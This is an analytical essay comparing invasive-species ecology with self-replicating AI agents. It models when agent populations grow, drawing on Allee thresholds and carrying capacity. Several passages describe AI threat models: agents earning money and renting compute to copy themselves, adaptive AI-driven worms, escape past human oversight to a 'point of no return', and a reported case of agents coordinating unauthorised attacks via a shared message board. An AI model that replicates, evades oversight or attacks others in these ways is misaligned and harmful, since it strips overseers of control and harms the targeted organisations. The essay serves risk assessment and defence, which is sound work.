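# Why self-sustaining capability does not imply dominance, from ecology to AI agents

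## The argument from self-sustaining to dominant, and its terms

A self-sustaining population replaces its losses using resources it obtains itself. In a colony of black ants under a garden path, the queen's eggs replace workers that die, and foragers bring in the food. Ivy-leaved toadflax, a small Mediterranean plant that British gardeners were growing by the early seventeenth century, escaped from gardens and has seeded itself in the cracks of old walls ever since. Software can also sustain itself. Conficker, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human action), was still turning up on neglected machines more than a decade after its release in 2008.

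None of these dominates its surroundings. The ants share the garden with the other species there, the toadflax grows mostly in old mortar, and Conficker has never infected the great majority of computers.

Yet people often infer that something will take over because it can sustain and copy itself. They reason this way about introduced species and, in recent years, about AI systems that might earn money, rent computers and set up copies of themselves. People find the inference persuasive because it has sometimes been right. Prickly pear cactus, which settlers brought to Australia, covered something like 24 million hectares by the 1920s and drove farmers off their land. But prickly pear and toadflax could both sustain themselves, so that ability can't explain why their outcomes differed.

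### Persistence, spread, abundance and dominance

Part of the inference's appeal comes from treating several different achievements as one.

Persistence means that a population is still there after many lifetimes of its members, because additions have kept up with losses. Spread means that it occupies new places. The Wollemi pine, a conifer, persists without spreading. Fewer than a hundred mature trees survive in the wild, in a few canyons north-west of Sydney.

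Abundance is how many members a group has, or what share of the local total they make up. A species can be widespread but scarce. Peregrine falcons, for example, breed on every continent except Antarctica but are uncommon almost everywhere, because each pair needs a large hunting area.

A population or an organisation is dominant when it holds so much of a resource, or so much control over the conditions others live under, that others depend on it for access. Bristlemouths, finger-length deep-sea fish, are probably the most numerous vertebrates on Earth. They are not dominant in this sense because, as far as anyone knows, they don't determine what other deep-sea animals can eat or where they can live.

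The last term, irreversible control, means dominance that no available effort could end. Prickly pear had come close to dominance over large parts of Queensland when, in 1926, the Australian authorities released a South American moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus. Within about a decade, most of the infestation was gone.

### Five premises and the evidence for each

Written out in full, the argument has five lines.

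1. The system can replace its own losses.
2. Therefore it grows.
3. Growth continues until the population is very large.
4. A very large population controls its environment.
5. That control cannot be undone.

Records of gains and losses can show whether a system replaces its own losses. An ecologist counts births and deaths and checks that immigration is not sustaining the population. For a software agent, the equivalent is to compare its earnings with its computing costs and measure how often its attempts to copy itself produce a working copy that can make further copies.

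The "therefore" in the next line is not justified, because a population can replace its losses without growing. Growth requires a surplus. The usual measure is the reproduction number, the average number of new members each member adds before it dies or stops running. After ten generations, a hundred members become about 619 if the reproduction number is 1.2 and about 35 if it is 0.9. If it is exactly 1, there are still a hundred, and the population is fully self-sustaining.

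*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies this accounting to AI. In its model, a new copy joins the population only once it is running and able to help add others, so copying files or renting a server does not count as growth. Agents leave the population when they exhaust their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are found and shut down by a defender. Suppose each agent works alone. In each interval, it adds copies with probability *q*, each success adds an average of *κ* new agents, and a fraction *μ* of the existing agents disappear. The population then grows only if *κq* is larger than *μ*.

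Some made-up numbers show how easily copying and growing come apart. Let one attempt in ten succeed, let each success add two agents, and let a quarter of all agents vanish per interval. A thousand agents then add about 200 copies and lose 250. The reproduction number is 0.8. An observer would see copies appearing all the time, in a population on its way out. A single successful copy in a laboratory therefore shows that *q* is above zero, and it leaves the other two quantities unmeasured. (When agents cooperate, *q* may itself rise with their number, which can create a population threshold for growth.)

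Suppose the reproduction number does exceed one. The third line still needs the growth to go on for a long time, and here the shape of the growth curve matters. If every member keeps adding at the same net rate *r*, whatever the population's size *N*, growth is exponential:

dN/dt = rN

The simplest correction for limited resources gives logistic growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

*K* is the carrying capacity, the population size at which additions and losses balance, given the resources available. While *N* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to one and the two equations give nearly the same growth. As *N* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The table shows growth from ten initial members with *r* = 0.5 per week and, for the logistic case, *K* = 1,000.

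| Week | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 74 | 69 |
| 10 | 1,484 | 600 |
| 20 | about 220,000 | 996 |

No realistic count could distinguish the curves at week four, but by week twenty they differ by a factor of more than two hundred. Even an accurate report of fast early growth is therefore weak evidence about final size. The equation also treats *r* and *K* as separate quantities, so a population can double every day at first and still level off at two hundred.

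Crawley and Tanaka's model is exponential because they hold *κ* constant, which amounts to assuming that computing power, stolen credentials and recruitable systems do not become scarce over the range of sizes they study. They acknowledge that *κ* should vary with population size when these resources do become scarce. Their model addresses only whether growth starts, so evidence about where it stops has to come from the record of how large introduced species and botnets (networks of compromised computers that act together, usually for an operator) have become. The logistic curve is also an idealisation. Real carrying capacities change when rivals arrive or when a population finds something new to live on, and some introduced species boom and then collapse well below their peak.

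Showing that a large population has control requires comparing what happens to everyone else when the population is present and when it is absent. Counting its members isn't enough, because bristlemouths are enormously numerous but control little, and a single family of beavers can flood a valley.

The evidence on irreversibility comes from past attempts at removal. AI has no such history on the scale the argument imagines, so the discussion relies on scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, uses "loss of control" for cases where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. It adds that experts disagree about how likely such cases are and how severe they would be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference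 between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The fifth premise is true only if regaining control is impossible. An outbreak of replicating agents that took years and a fortune to clear up would be a disaster, but it would not meet that condition, because people would have regained control.

### The argument as applied to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and memory so it can carry out multi-step tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* emphasizes independence in its definition. An agent plans, adapts, and acts on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so an agent built on one does not need to steal its own parameters from a company's servers before making a copy.

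The working definition of replication for such agents comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and their term was "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this capability to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

- make money, whether by freelance work or by crime;
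- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own parameters and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Later writers often shorten "autonomous replication and adaptation" to "autonomous replication", meaning that an agent sets up working copies of itself and obtains what they need to run, without human help. The shorter phrase leaves out adaptation, which matters more than replication to the argument about dominance.

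Kinniment and colleagues' definition does not require a system to be able to break out of its developer's servers, because they wanted the definition to apply even where someone had already leaked or stolen the parameters. They tested four simple agents, built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of the day, on twelve tasks they judged easier than real replication. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The definition is still used, though the test results are now of historical interest.

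Their reason for caring about the capability was narrower than the five-premise argument. They wrote that once a system can multiply outside human control, it becomes much harder to put an upper bound on what it might do, because evaluators have to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Those copies might pay for faster hardware or train better successors. They might also just carry out ordinary blackmail and ransomware on a very large scale. This is a claim about what evaluators can rule out, not a prediction that the copies will come to dominate anything.

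Other writers do predict dominance. In the popular form of the argument, somebody gives a coding agent fifty dollars and sets it to work on freelance programming jobs. It earns forty dollars on the first job and spends thirty on computing, for a profit of ten dollars. Once it has saved enough, it pays for a copy of itself and passes on what it has learned. The remaining steps are that agents that earn more than they spend will survive, survivors will replicate, replicators will evolve, and their descendants will move into every economic niche.

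Advocates of this view offer such stories as illustrations, not forecasts, and they acknowledge limits. In their telling, the freelance market fills up after a few months, margins shrink, and many lineages of agents go broke, so the market has roughly a carrying capacity. They reply that agents evolve. One descendant gives up freelancing to sell its own software, another takes deposits from clients and disappears, a third starts a marketplace for other agents, and each new trade raises the carrying capacity. The third premise, that growth continues until the population is very large, therefore depends on agents finding new sources of income faster than they exhaust the old ones. The fifty-dollar budget doesn't show that they would, because an agent could make a ten-dollar profit on each job for years without ever finding a second line of business.

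Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, extend the argument to irreversibility. Their account of the capability follows the four-part definition almost item by item. They argue that once an AI system can replicate reliably, monitoring its traffic or switching off servers stops working, because the system could spread across the world's computing infrastructure, conceal itself and keep improving. Copies that are better at evading detection or making money would displace the rest. In their account, this process ends at a "point of no return", after which humans could not restore oversight. This argument also depends mostly on selection, which has to make the agents numerous and then impossible to remove. Grey and Segerie do not estimate here how fast either would happen against people trying to prevent it.

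Selection also needs a selector. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, and points out that, at least at first, humans will decide which systems get computing power and so which lineages grow. This is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. An agent that buys its own computing power weakens human control somewhat but doesn't end it, because an honest agent still needs customers who choose to pay and a cloud company that chooses to rent to it. An agent that steals its computing power needs neither, but it faces defenders trying to stop it.

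The shortest objection to this argument appeared in online replies to early studies of AI self-replication. People pointed out that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without becoming a threat on anything like this scale. They gave two reasons. Viruses are fragile, so a serious effort to patch the flaw they exploit stops them. Copying also doesn't make them more capable. A program that encrypts files for ransom can't take control of a car, however many machines it infects.

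This case works as a counterexample to the bare inference from self-sustaining to dominant, because some programs copied themselves and lasted for years without becoming dominant. It is less secure as a forecast about agents, because both reasons for that outcome depend on the program staying the same. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has already weakened the reason about patching, since a worm steered by an AI agent is not tied to a set of flaws chosen in advance. The other reason has held up better, because even a very capable agent that copies itself produces more of the same agent, and the copies add new abilities only if they can pool their efforts or pay for improvements to themselves.

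## When a self-copying population grows

A population of AI agents can shrink even if the agents copy themselves reliably, for example if they last ten days on average and each needs twelve days to produce a working copy.

For agents that work alone, the size of the population makes no difference. Crawley and Tanaka write the expected change over one interval as

change in N = N(κq − μ)

with *q*, as before, the chance of success, *κ* the agents added per success and *μ* the fraction lost. Because *N* multiplies the gains and the losses alike, ten thousand agents with a poor success rate decline at the same percentage rate as ten. Growth requires *q* to exceed *μ/κ*.

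A small change in ability can therefore switch a population between growth and decline. With two agents added per success and a quarter of the population lost each interval, as in the earlier example, the critical value of *q* is 0.125. After fifty intervals, a thousand agents would shrink to about 605 if *q* were 0.12 but grow to about 1,645 if it were 0.13. An evaluator would need thousands of trials to tell those two success rates apart, so even a careful replication experiment might not show whether a population would grow or die out.

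Population size starts to matter when agents help one another. Ecologists have studied this effect in animals for almost a century and, in one case, have measured it across several American states.

### The spongy moth and the strong Allee effect

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish survived longer in water poisoned with colloidal silver when they were in a group than when they were alone. Ecologists now use "Allee effect" for any case in which members of a population do better when there are more of them. Under a weak Allee effect, a sparse population still grows, but slowly. Under a strong Allee effect, a population below a certain threshold shrinks, even in a place where a population of the same species above that threshold would grow.

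The spongy moth, called the gypsy moth in most of the scientific literature, has a strong Allee effect. Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French lithographer, was rearing the species in his backyard in Medford, Massachusetts, in about 1869 when a storm tore the netting and some caterpillars escaped. The moth took about twenty years to spread its first 500 metres, according to *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island*. It has since stripped the leaves from tens of millions of hectares of American forest.

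Gypsy moths have trouble finding mates when their numbers are low. Females in the North American population can't fly, so they release a scent and wait for males to reach them. *The role of Allee effects in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar (L.), invasions* (Tobin, Robinet and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers tethered unmated females to trees and checked them after 24 hours. Few females had mated where males were scarce, but nearly all had where males were plentiful. The usual model assumes that males search independently, so the chance that no male finds a given female falls exponentially as the density of males rises.

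Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues (2006), in *Allee effects and pulsed invasion by the gypsy moth*, measured where the threshold lies. They compared catches in consecutive years from a government programme that sets more than 100,000 scent-baited traps a year along the edge of the spongy moth's range. Populations below about 17 moths per trap were more likely to fall than to rise the next year. Between 17 and about 687 they were more likely to rise, and above 687 they tended to fall again. The upper figure is only loosely a carrying capacity, because the moth's numbers rise and fall with outbreaks roughly every ten years.

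The threshold also explains why quarantine records show the moth invading new counties in bursts about four years apart between 1960 and 2002. People accidentally carry the insects long distances, but small groups of arrivals usually fall below the threshold and die out. Populations near the edge of the range have to grow until they send out many emigrants at once. The range then expands suddenly and stalls again. Johnson and colleagues reproduced the four-year cycle in a simulation, and it disappeared when they removed either the Allee effect or the long-distance jumps.

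The threshold varies by region, even within one species. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, divided the invasion front into cells five kilometres across and calculated how often the number of moths in a cell held steady or grew from one year to the next. In Wisconsin, this became more likely than not at 2.2 moths per trap. In West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina, the threshold was 20.7. In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, moth numbers were more likely to fall at any density the traps could measure, possibly because the moth's preferred trees are less common there. In all three regions, the moth spread more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger.

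Most new colonies die out on their own. Tobin and colleagues' 2009 review cites records from Washington State, where people keep bringing the moth in by accident. Of 192 potential colonies detected between 1974 and 1996, 162 died out with no intervention, 123 of them within a year. Colonies where traps caught more than seven males almost always survived.

A threshold also makes it possible to eliminate a colony without killing every moth. Aircraft scatter flakes carrying synthetic female scent so that males can't find the females, and a sparse colony collapses even though the treatment kills nothing. The USDA Forest Service, which manages the containment programme, reports that the programme has slowed the moth's spread by 83% from its historical rate.

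### How cooperation could give AI agents a threshold

Crawley and Tanaka ask whether cooperating AI agents could have the same kind of threshold. They cite an incident of unwanted cooperation in which OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's internal systems, shared the vulnerabilities they found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations.

In the cooperative version of the model, all *N* agents work on one shared attempt per interval. The attempt succeeds with probability *p(N)*, and a success adds *κ* new agents for every existing member:

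change in N = N[κp(N) − μ]

This is the earlier equation with *p(N)* in place of *q*, so the outcome depends on how quickly *p* rises with *N*. To work that out, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. The agents must find an opening, gain access, obtain computing power, install the model and check that it runs, and most paths fail.

They assume that searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths, and therefore the work, by a constant factor. Every doubling of the work then removes the same percentage of the remaining failures. Finally, they assume that useful work is proportional to the number of agents, because the agents search different branches and pool what they find. Together these assumptions give

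p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here *N_ref* is the size of a tested population and *p_ref* is its success rate. Crawley and Tanaka call *β* the collaboration gain. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10. Growth requires *μ/κ*, which is 0.20, so the 16 agents would die out. With *β* at 0.035, the population at which growth begins follows in three steps:

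1. The chance of failure has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, a factor of 1.125.
2. So (N/16)^0.035 must equal 1.125, which makes N/16 equal to 1.125^(1/0.035), or about 28.9.
3. The critical population is 16 × 28.9, or about 463.

The expected number of agents falls when there are fewer than 463 and rises when there are more, although no individual agent has improved. A laboratory that tested only the 16 would correctly expect their number to fall, but would wrongly expect the same of a thousand.

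The cooperation in this example is weak. Doubling the number of agents removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures, and reaching a 50% success rate would take more than 300 million agents. Growth is also slow just above the threshold. If each success adds one agent per member, a population of 926, twice the critical size, grows by about 2% per interval.

Because *β* is so small, modest changes in other values move the threshold a long way. If a defender found agents slightly faster, raising *μ/κ* from 0.20 to 0.22, the critical population would rise from 463 to about 950. Improving the agents lowers the threshold. If the 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical population would be about 90, and at 20% there would be no threshold to cross.

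The formula also implies that a defender could stop growth without shutting down any agents, by blocking the channels they share. Agents that can't communicate can't pool their work, so five hundred agents split into ten isolated groups count as ten populations of fifty, each far below the threshold of 463. This would work roughly as synthetic scent does on the moths.

### Adding a limit on machines

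Above the threshold, Crawley and Tanaka's population grows without end, because the model never runs short of machines. One extra factor changes that. The extension below is not part of their paper, and its numbers are only illustrative. Let *H* be the number of machines the agents could reach and use, with one agent on each. Multiplying *κ* by the share of those machines still free gives

change in N = N[κ(1 − N/H)p(N) − μ]

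The table keeps every other number from the worked example.

| Reachable machines (H) | Smallest population that grows | Growth stops near | Share of machines held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 463 | Never | n/a |
| 1,000,000 | 465 | 462,000 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 480 | 36,000 | 36% |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 | 24% |
| 10,000 | None | n/a | n/a |

With 100,000 reachable machines, the threshold hardly changes, but growth stops when the agents hold a little over a third of the machines. Agents keep disappearing at the same rate while free machines become harder to find, so eventually new copies only replace the agents that are lost.

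With 10,000 machines, no population grows, whatever its starting size. The most favourable size is about 1,100 agents, where cooperation has raised the success rate to 0.224 but only 89% of the machines are still free. Multiplying the two gives 0.199, just short of the 0.20 required. With about 10,300 machines, populations within a narrow range of sizes do grow, so the exact cut-off means little. More generally, a population can need more members to start growing than its surroundings can support. The moths of Ohio, Indiana and Illinois may be in a similar position, since their populations did not reliably replace themselves at any density.

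Crawley and Tanaka use "takeoff" to mean the point at which expected additions exceed expected losses. This is different from takeover, because a population can take off and then level off on 4,800 machines, and the equation does not include whether anyone else depends on those machines. In reality, *H* also changes, rising when agents discover a new software flaw and falling again when people patch it.

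### Losses that change with numbers

The model assumes that each agent's risk of loss is the same at any population size, though Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that larger populations may be easier to detect. Evidence from the moths suggests that risk can either rise or fall as a population grows. Mice and other small mammals are among the main killers of moths in sparse populations, but they eat many other things, so their own numbers don't rise when moths become common. Fungal and viral disease spreads from caterpillar to caterpillar, so it does little harm to sparse populations but destroys dense ones.

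Both patterns have plausible counterparts among defenders. A security team that can investigate twenty incidents a week resembles the mice because it removes most of a small population but only a small fraction of a large one. This would make crossing the threshold more rewarding. Detection resembles the disease when each catch makes later ones easier. With more copies around, somebody catches one sooner, and that copy may show other defenders what to look for.

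In the worked example, a small increase in detection would prevent takeoff. Doubling the population from 463 raises its success rate only from 0.20 to 0.219. If *μ/κ* rose by two percentage points with every doubling, the increase would cancel the benefit of cooperation, and the population would never grow. Stronger cooperation could outweigh such an increase.

### Gains that scale with the population

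The assumption that a success adds *κ* agents per existing member suits some break-ins better than others. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a shared gate that every member can use to set up new agents in parallel once the group finds a way through. A flaw in widely used software would work this way, but a stolen cloud account would not, because its spending limit is the same for sixteen agents as for sixteen hundred. If each success instead added a fixed 100 agents, and a fifth of the population still disappeared every interval, there would be no threshold. A small population would grow at first and then settle at about 73.

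The equation also tracks averages, while each joint attempt succeeds or fails as a whole. At the critical population of 463, with one new agent per member on success and a 20% loss each interval, a success brings the total to about 833 and a failure cuts it to about 370. If the success rate is one in five, five intervals with exactly one success leave about 340 agents. The average across many populations stays level only because a few lucky ones grow a lot. A typical population would therefore need to start well above 463 to have good prospects, although the difference shrinks if each success adds only a few per cent.

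### What is known about the collaboration gain

No published test measures how the chance of setting up new agents rises with the number of agents trying. Crawley and Tanaka use the closest public data, from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model family that can run several agents in parallel. OpenAI reported scores for 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, neither of which involves setting up another agent. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known vulnerability, and BrowseComp tests whether they can find obscure information on the web.

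The fitted values of *β* range from 0.025 to 0.069 for exploits and from 0.113 to 0.328 for web searches, depending on how much reasoning the model does. In the worked example, the critical population would range from about 88 to about 1,780 across the exploit values alone, and would be 23 at the highest web-search value. Each fit uses three data points. Crawley and Tanaka treat the exercise as a consistency check and warn that many other curves would pass through the same points and diverge widely at larger populations.

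Data on larger teams come from ordinary software work. Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Agensh*, 2026) had agents rebuild complex programs from scratch within six hours, with no central coordinator. On the benchmark's five hardest tasks, going from 1 agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed from 19.31% to 28.78%. If that share is treated as a success rate, the implied *β* is about 0.026, near the bottom of the exploit range. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points.

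Adding agents can also make performance worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. The fixed budget makes this comparison less favorable to teams than Crawley and Tanaka's setting, where every new agent brings its own computing power. But setting up a copy also involves steps that have to happen in order, and extra agents can't install a model on a machine before it has been broken into.

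The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best predictor of whether a team helps is how well a single agent performs. Once a single agent performs well enough, adding more is unlikely to improve the result. If the same holds for replication, cooperation matters most for agents that replicate poorly on their own, like those in the worked example.

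Crawley and Tanaka test how their threshold changes when teamwork is less efficient. If useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents (as *N* to the power 0.72), the threshold rises from 463 agents to about 1,714. If work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a single coordinator, the threshold is about 550, but no population grows unless *β* exceeds about 0.026. If crowding eventually makes additional agents a hindrance, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow, so there is an upper limit even with unlimited machines. In this last case, growth requires a *β* above about 0.033, and two of the five values fitted to the exploit benchmark are lower than that.

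### Testing larger populations gradually

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and say it doesn't establish whether any current population of agents is near a threshold. Their practical concern is that companies test smaller populations than they run. The published cybersecurity results cover at most 16 agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once.

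Under a proposal called "population pacing", developers would increase the number of agents step by step in a controlled environment, measure how the success rate changes, estimate the critical population, and keep deployments below it. Because the critical population is lower for more capable agents, developers would repeat the process for each new generation of models.

Testing at more than one population size is worthwhile even if the model is wrong in detail, as long as larger groups sometimes succeed where small ones fail. A usable estimate of the success rates would be harder to get, because distinguishing a rate of 0.10 from one of 0.20 with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly two hundred attempts at each size. With 463 agents per attempt, the larger size alone would require about 90,000 agent-runs.

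A laboratory can measure *p(N)* on its own machines, but *κ* and *μ* depend on how many agents a stolen account can support and how fast real defenders respond. The moth's threshold differed almost tenfold between Wisconsin and the southern Appalachians, so a critical population estimated in one environment may be badly wrong in another. A developer can pace only the agents it runs itself. With an open-weight model, other people decide how many agents to start with.

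## How many introduced species spread, and why many stop

People have moved species around the world for centuries, on purpose and by accident. Few of these introductions were planned experiments, and the records are patchy. But the records cover thousands of species over long periods, which makes them the best available evidence on whether a self-sustaining population usually keeps growing until it is very large.

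### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) divides an invasion into four stages, each with its own barriers. It combines the barriers botanists had used to describe plant invasions with the stages zoologists had used to describe animal invasions.

| Stage | Barriers | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | The species never leaves its native range |
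| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | It lives abroad only in cages, tanks or gardens |
| Establishment | Survival and reproduction | Individuals in the wild die, or don't breed enough to replace themselves |
| Spread | Dispersal and unfamiliar environments | The population sustains itself, but only near where it started |

Many species, such as insects in cargo and larvae in ships' ballast water, skip the captivity barrier because they arrive directly in the new environment.

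A self-sustaining population has completed the third stage, and Blackburn and colleagues list three categories beyond it. In the first, some individuals survive far from the point of introduction. In the second, they also breed there. They call a species fully invasive only in the last category, when it survives and breeds at many sites across a range of habitats. Their definition deliberately leaves out harm, so a species can be invasive in their sense without causing any.

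One species can reach different stages in different places. Budgerigars, native to Australia, occasionally escape from cages in Britain but soon die. On Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, a small free-flying population bred from 1972 to 1975, apparently only because people gave it food and shelter. In Florida, budgerigars established themselves and spread quite widely before declining for unknown reasons.

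The last stage, spread, is hard because a population must establish itself again in each new place. The farther it gets from its starting point, the less the climate, soil and neighbouring species tend to resemble those it first coped with, so success in one place is weak evidence that it will succeed in a distant one.

Introduced species can fail to establish even when people deliberately help them. Australian researchers formally assessed at least 45 species as possible biological controls for *Mimosa pigra*, an invasive shrub, and released 14 of them. They released one, the weevil *Sibinia fastigiata*, repeatedly. It had plenty of food and no physical barrier to cross, but it never established, perhaps because the shrub flowers at different times in Australia than in its native range. The moth *Carmenta mimosa* disperses slowly, but people moved it around, and by 2004 it had almost reached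 the limits of the shrub's Australian range.

### The tens rule and later tests

For a long time, ecologists' best-known estimate of how many species get through these stages was the "tens rule". In *The varying success of invaders* (1996), Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed that about one in ten imported species appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. A thousand imported species would then produce ten established ones, one of them a pest. Williamson and Fitter counted anything from about 5% to 20% as "ten per cent", and they listed exceptions, including crop plants in Britain and introduced birds in Hawaii.

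Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests of the tens rule from 65 publications and found no support for it. On average, roughly half of the introduced vertebrate species got past each step of an invasion, compared with about a quarter of the introduced plants and invertebrates. They suggested replacing the tens rule with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms.

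The difference compounds with each step. This table starts with 1,000 species already released into the wild and applies the same rate to establishment and then to spread.

| Share passing each step | Species that establish | Species that also spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 25% | 250 | about 63 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |

The share of introduced vertebrate species that spread is 25 times what the tens rule predicts. Anyone who used the rule to judge whether importing a new mammal was safe would have badly underestimated the risk.

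About half of established vertebrate species do not spread, and about three-quarters of established plant and invertebrate species do not. So even in the group with the highest rate of spread, we cannot assume that a self-sustaining species will become widespread. These rates are averages over several steps and many regions, so they give only a rough idea of the odds for any particular species.

### How many established species do harm

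The broadest count comes from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the world's biodiversity. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide. The assessment classes as invasive only the more than 3,500 that have documented harmful effects on nature. This definition is stricter than the one Blackburn and colleagues use, because a species must do damage as well as spread.

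| Group | Species with documented harm | Share of the group's established alien species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

Across all groups, the share averages a little under one in ten, which is close to the last step of the tens rule. But it differs nearly fourfold between plants and invertebrates.

These are minimum figures, because a species is counted as harmful only after somebody has studied it. Only 7% of reported impacts come from Africa, compared with 34% from the Americas, and Roy and colleagues name Africa as one of the regions where data collection most needs to improve. Some of the other 33,000 or so species are surely doing damage that nobody has documented.

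The count also doesn't show how many species are dominant. An insect that lowers the numbers of one native plant qualifies as invasive in the assessment, even if the rest of the ecosystem is unchanged. No one has counted the established species that control resources or conditions on which others depend, but they are presumably fewer than those that do documented harm.

### Unrecorded failures and late starters

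All these percentages depend on knowing how many species had the chance to succeed, and the records are worst for the failures. Nobody records a beetle that crawls out of a shipping container and dies the same week, but if it founds a population, someone will probably notice its descendants eventually.

This bias could be large enough to change whether the data support the tens rule. Suppose 100 species reach a country and 10 establish themselves, but 60 of the 90 failures go unrecorded. A researcher would find 10 successes among 40 known introductions and report a rate of 25%, the same as the rate found for plants and invertebrates. For the reported rate to reach the 50% found for vertebrates, 80 of the 90 failures would have to go unrecorded. That is harder to believe for mammals and birds, because people released many of them on purpose and wrote about it.

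Even bird records have gaps. In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain* (2013), Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff argued that the tens rule can't be tested adequately without data on unreported failures, and that published establishment rates for birds in both places are too high because those failures are left out. Williamson had helped propose the rule, so he had some stake in the answer, but the problem is real.

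Established species that stay rare are easy to miss. The Mediterranean fruit fly, for example, may have lived in California for more than 50 years before anyone found it in 1975, according to work that the anthropologist John Hawks cites in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?* Leaving such species out of the count makes the share of established species that spread look higher than it is.

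Time lags bias the figures the other way. Some species spread as soon as they arrive, but others stay put for decades. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* (2024) recounts that zoologists first found *Marenzelleria* worms in the Baltic Sea in 1985, but that the worms did not become much more abundant across most of the sea until the mid-2000s. A survey in 1995 would therefore have listed them as established and unremarkable.

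Roy and colleagues write that a species that has long stayed local can start to spread when an animal that disperses its seeds arrives or a competitor disappears. They also note that many invasive species on islands occupy only a small part of the area that would suit them. Of all known alien species, 37% were first recorded after 1970, so many have had only a few decades to spread. Some species that have stayed local so far will spread later.

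Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. Still, so many self-sustaining populations have failed to spread without delay that they can't normally do so. A population that has stayed small for thirty years could still grow in the next thirty.

### How many arrive, and how often

Ecologists call the supply of newcomers "propagule pressure", which depends on how many individuals arrive at a time and how many times the species arrives. Both matter because a small population can die out by chance even when its reproduction number is above one.

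A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each individual can reproduce alone, births and deaths happen at random, and the reproduction number is *R*. If *R* is above one, the whole line of descendants from a single founder still dies out with probability 1/*R*. With *n* independent founders, the chance that at least one line survives is

P = 1 − (1/R)^n

With *R* at 1.2, a lone founder succeeds only about 17% of the time. For the same species in the same habitat, five founders succeed 60% of the time and twenty succeed 97%.

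Several releases also protect against disasters that hit a whole group at once. Suppose half of all releases run into a harsh winter that kills every animal. Twenty founders in a single release would then have about a 49% chance of success. Four releases of five, in different years, would have about a 76% chance that at least one survived. (For a species with a strong Allee effect, such as the spongy moth, splitting up the founders could be a mistake, because every group might fall below the threshold.)

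A failed introduction therefore doesn't show that a species can't live in a place. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of starlings in New York. Earlier releases had failed, but in 1890 and 1891 a local enthusiast released about a hundred birds in Central Park, and they founded a population that now covers most of North America.

Propagule pressure also makes it difficult to tell which species are good invaders. A bird species that settlers released fifty times may have succeeded only because it had more chances than one they released once. Blackburn and colleagues recommend comparing species that got past a given barrier with those that reached it and failed. A list of successful invaders without the matching failures gives little evidence of what made them succeed.

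### Why established populations level off

A population that survives its first years may still run out of suitable habitat, which largely determines *K*, the carrying capacity in the logistic equation. Ivy-leaved toadflax has had four hundred years to spread through Britain, but it still depends mostly on old walls.

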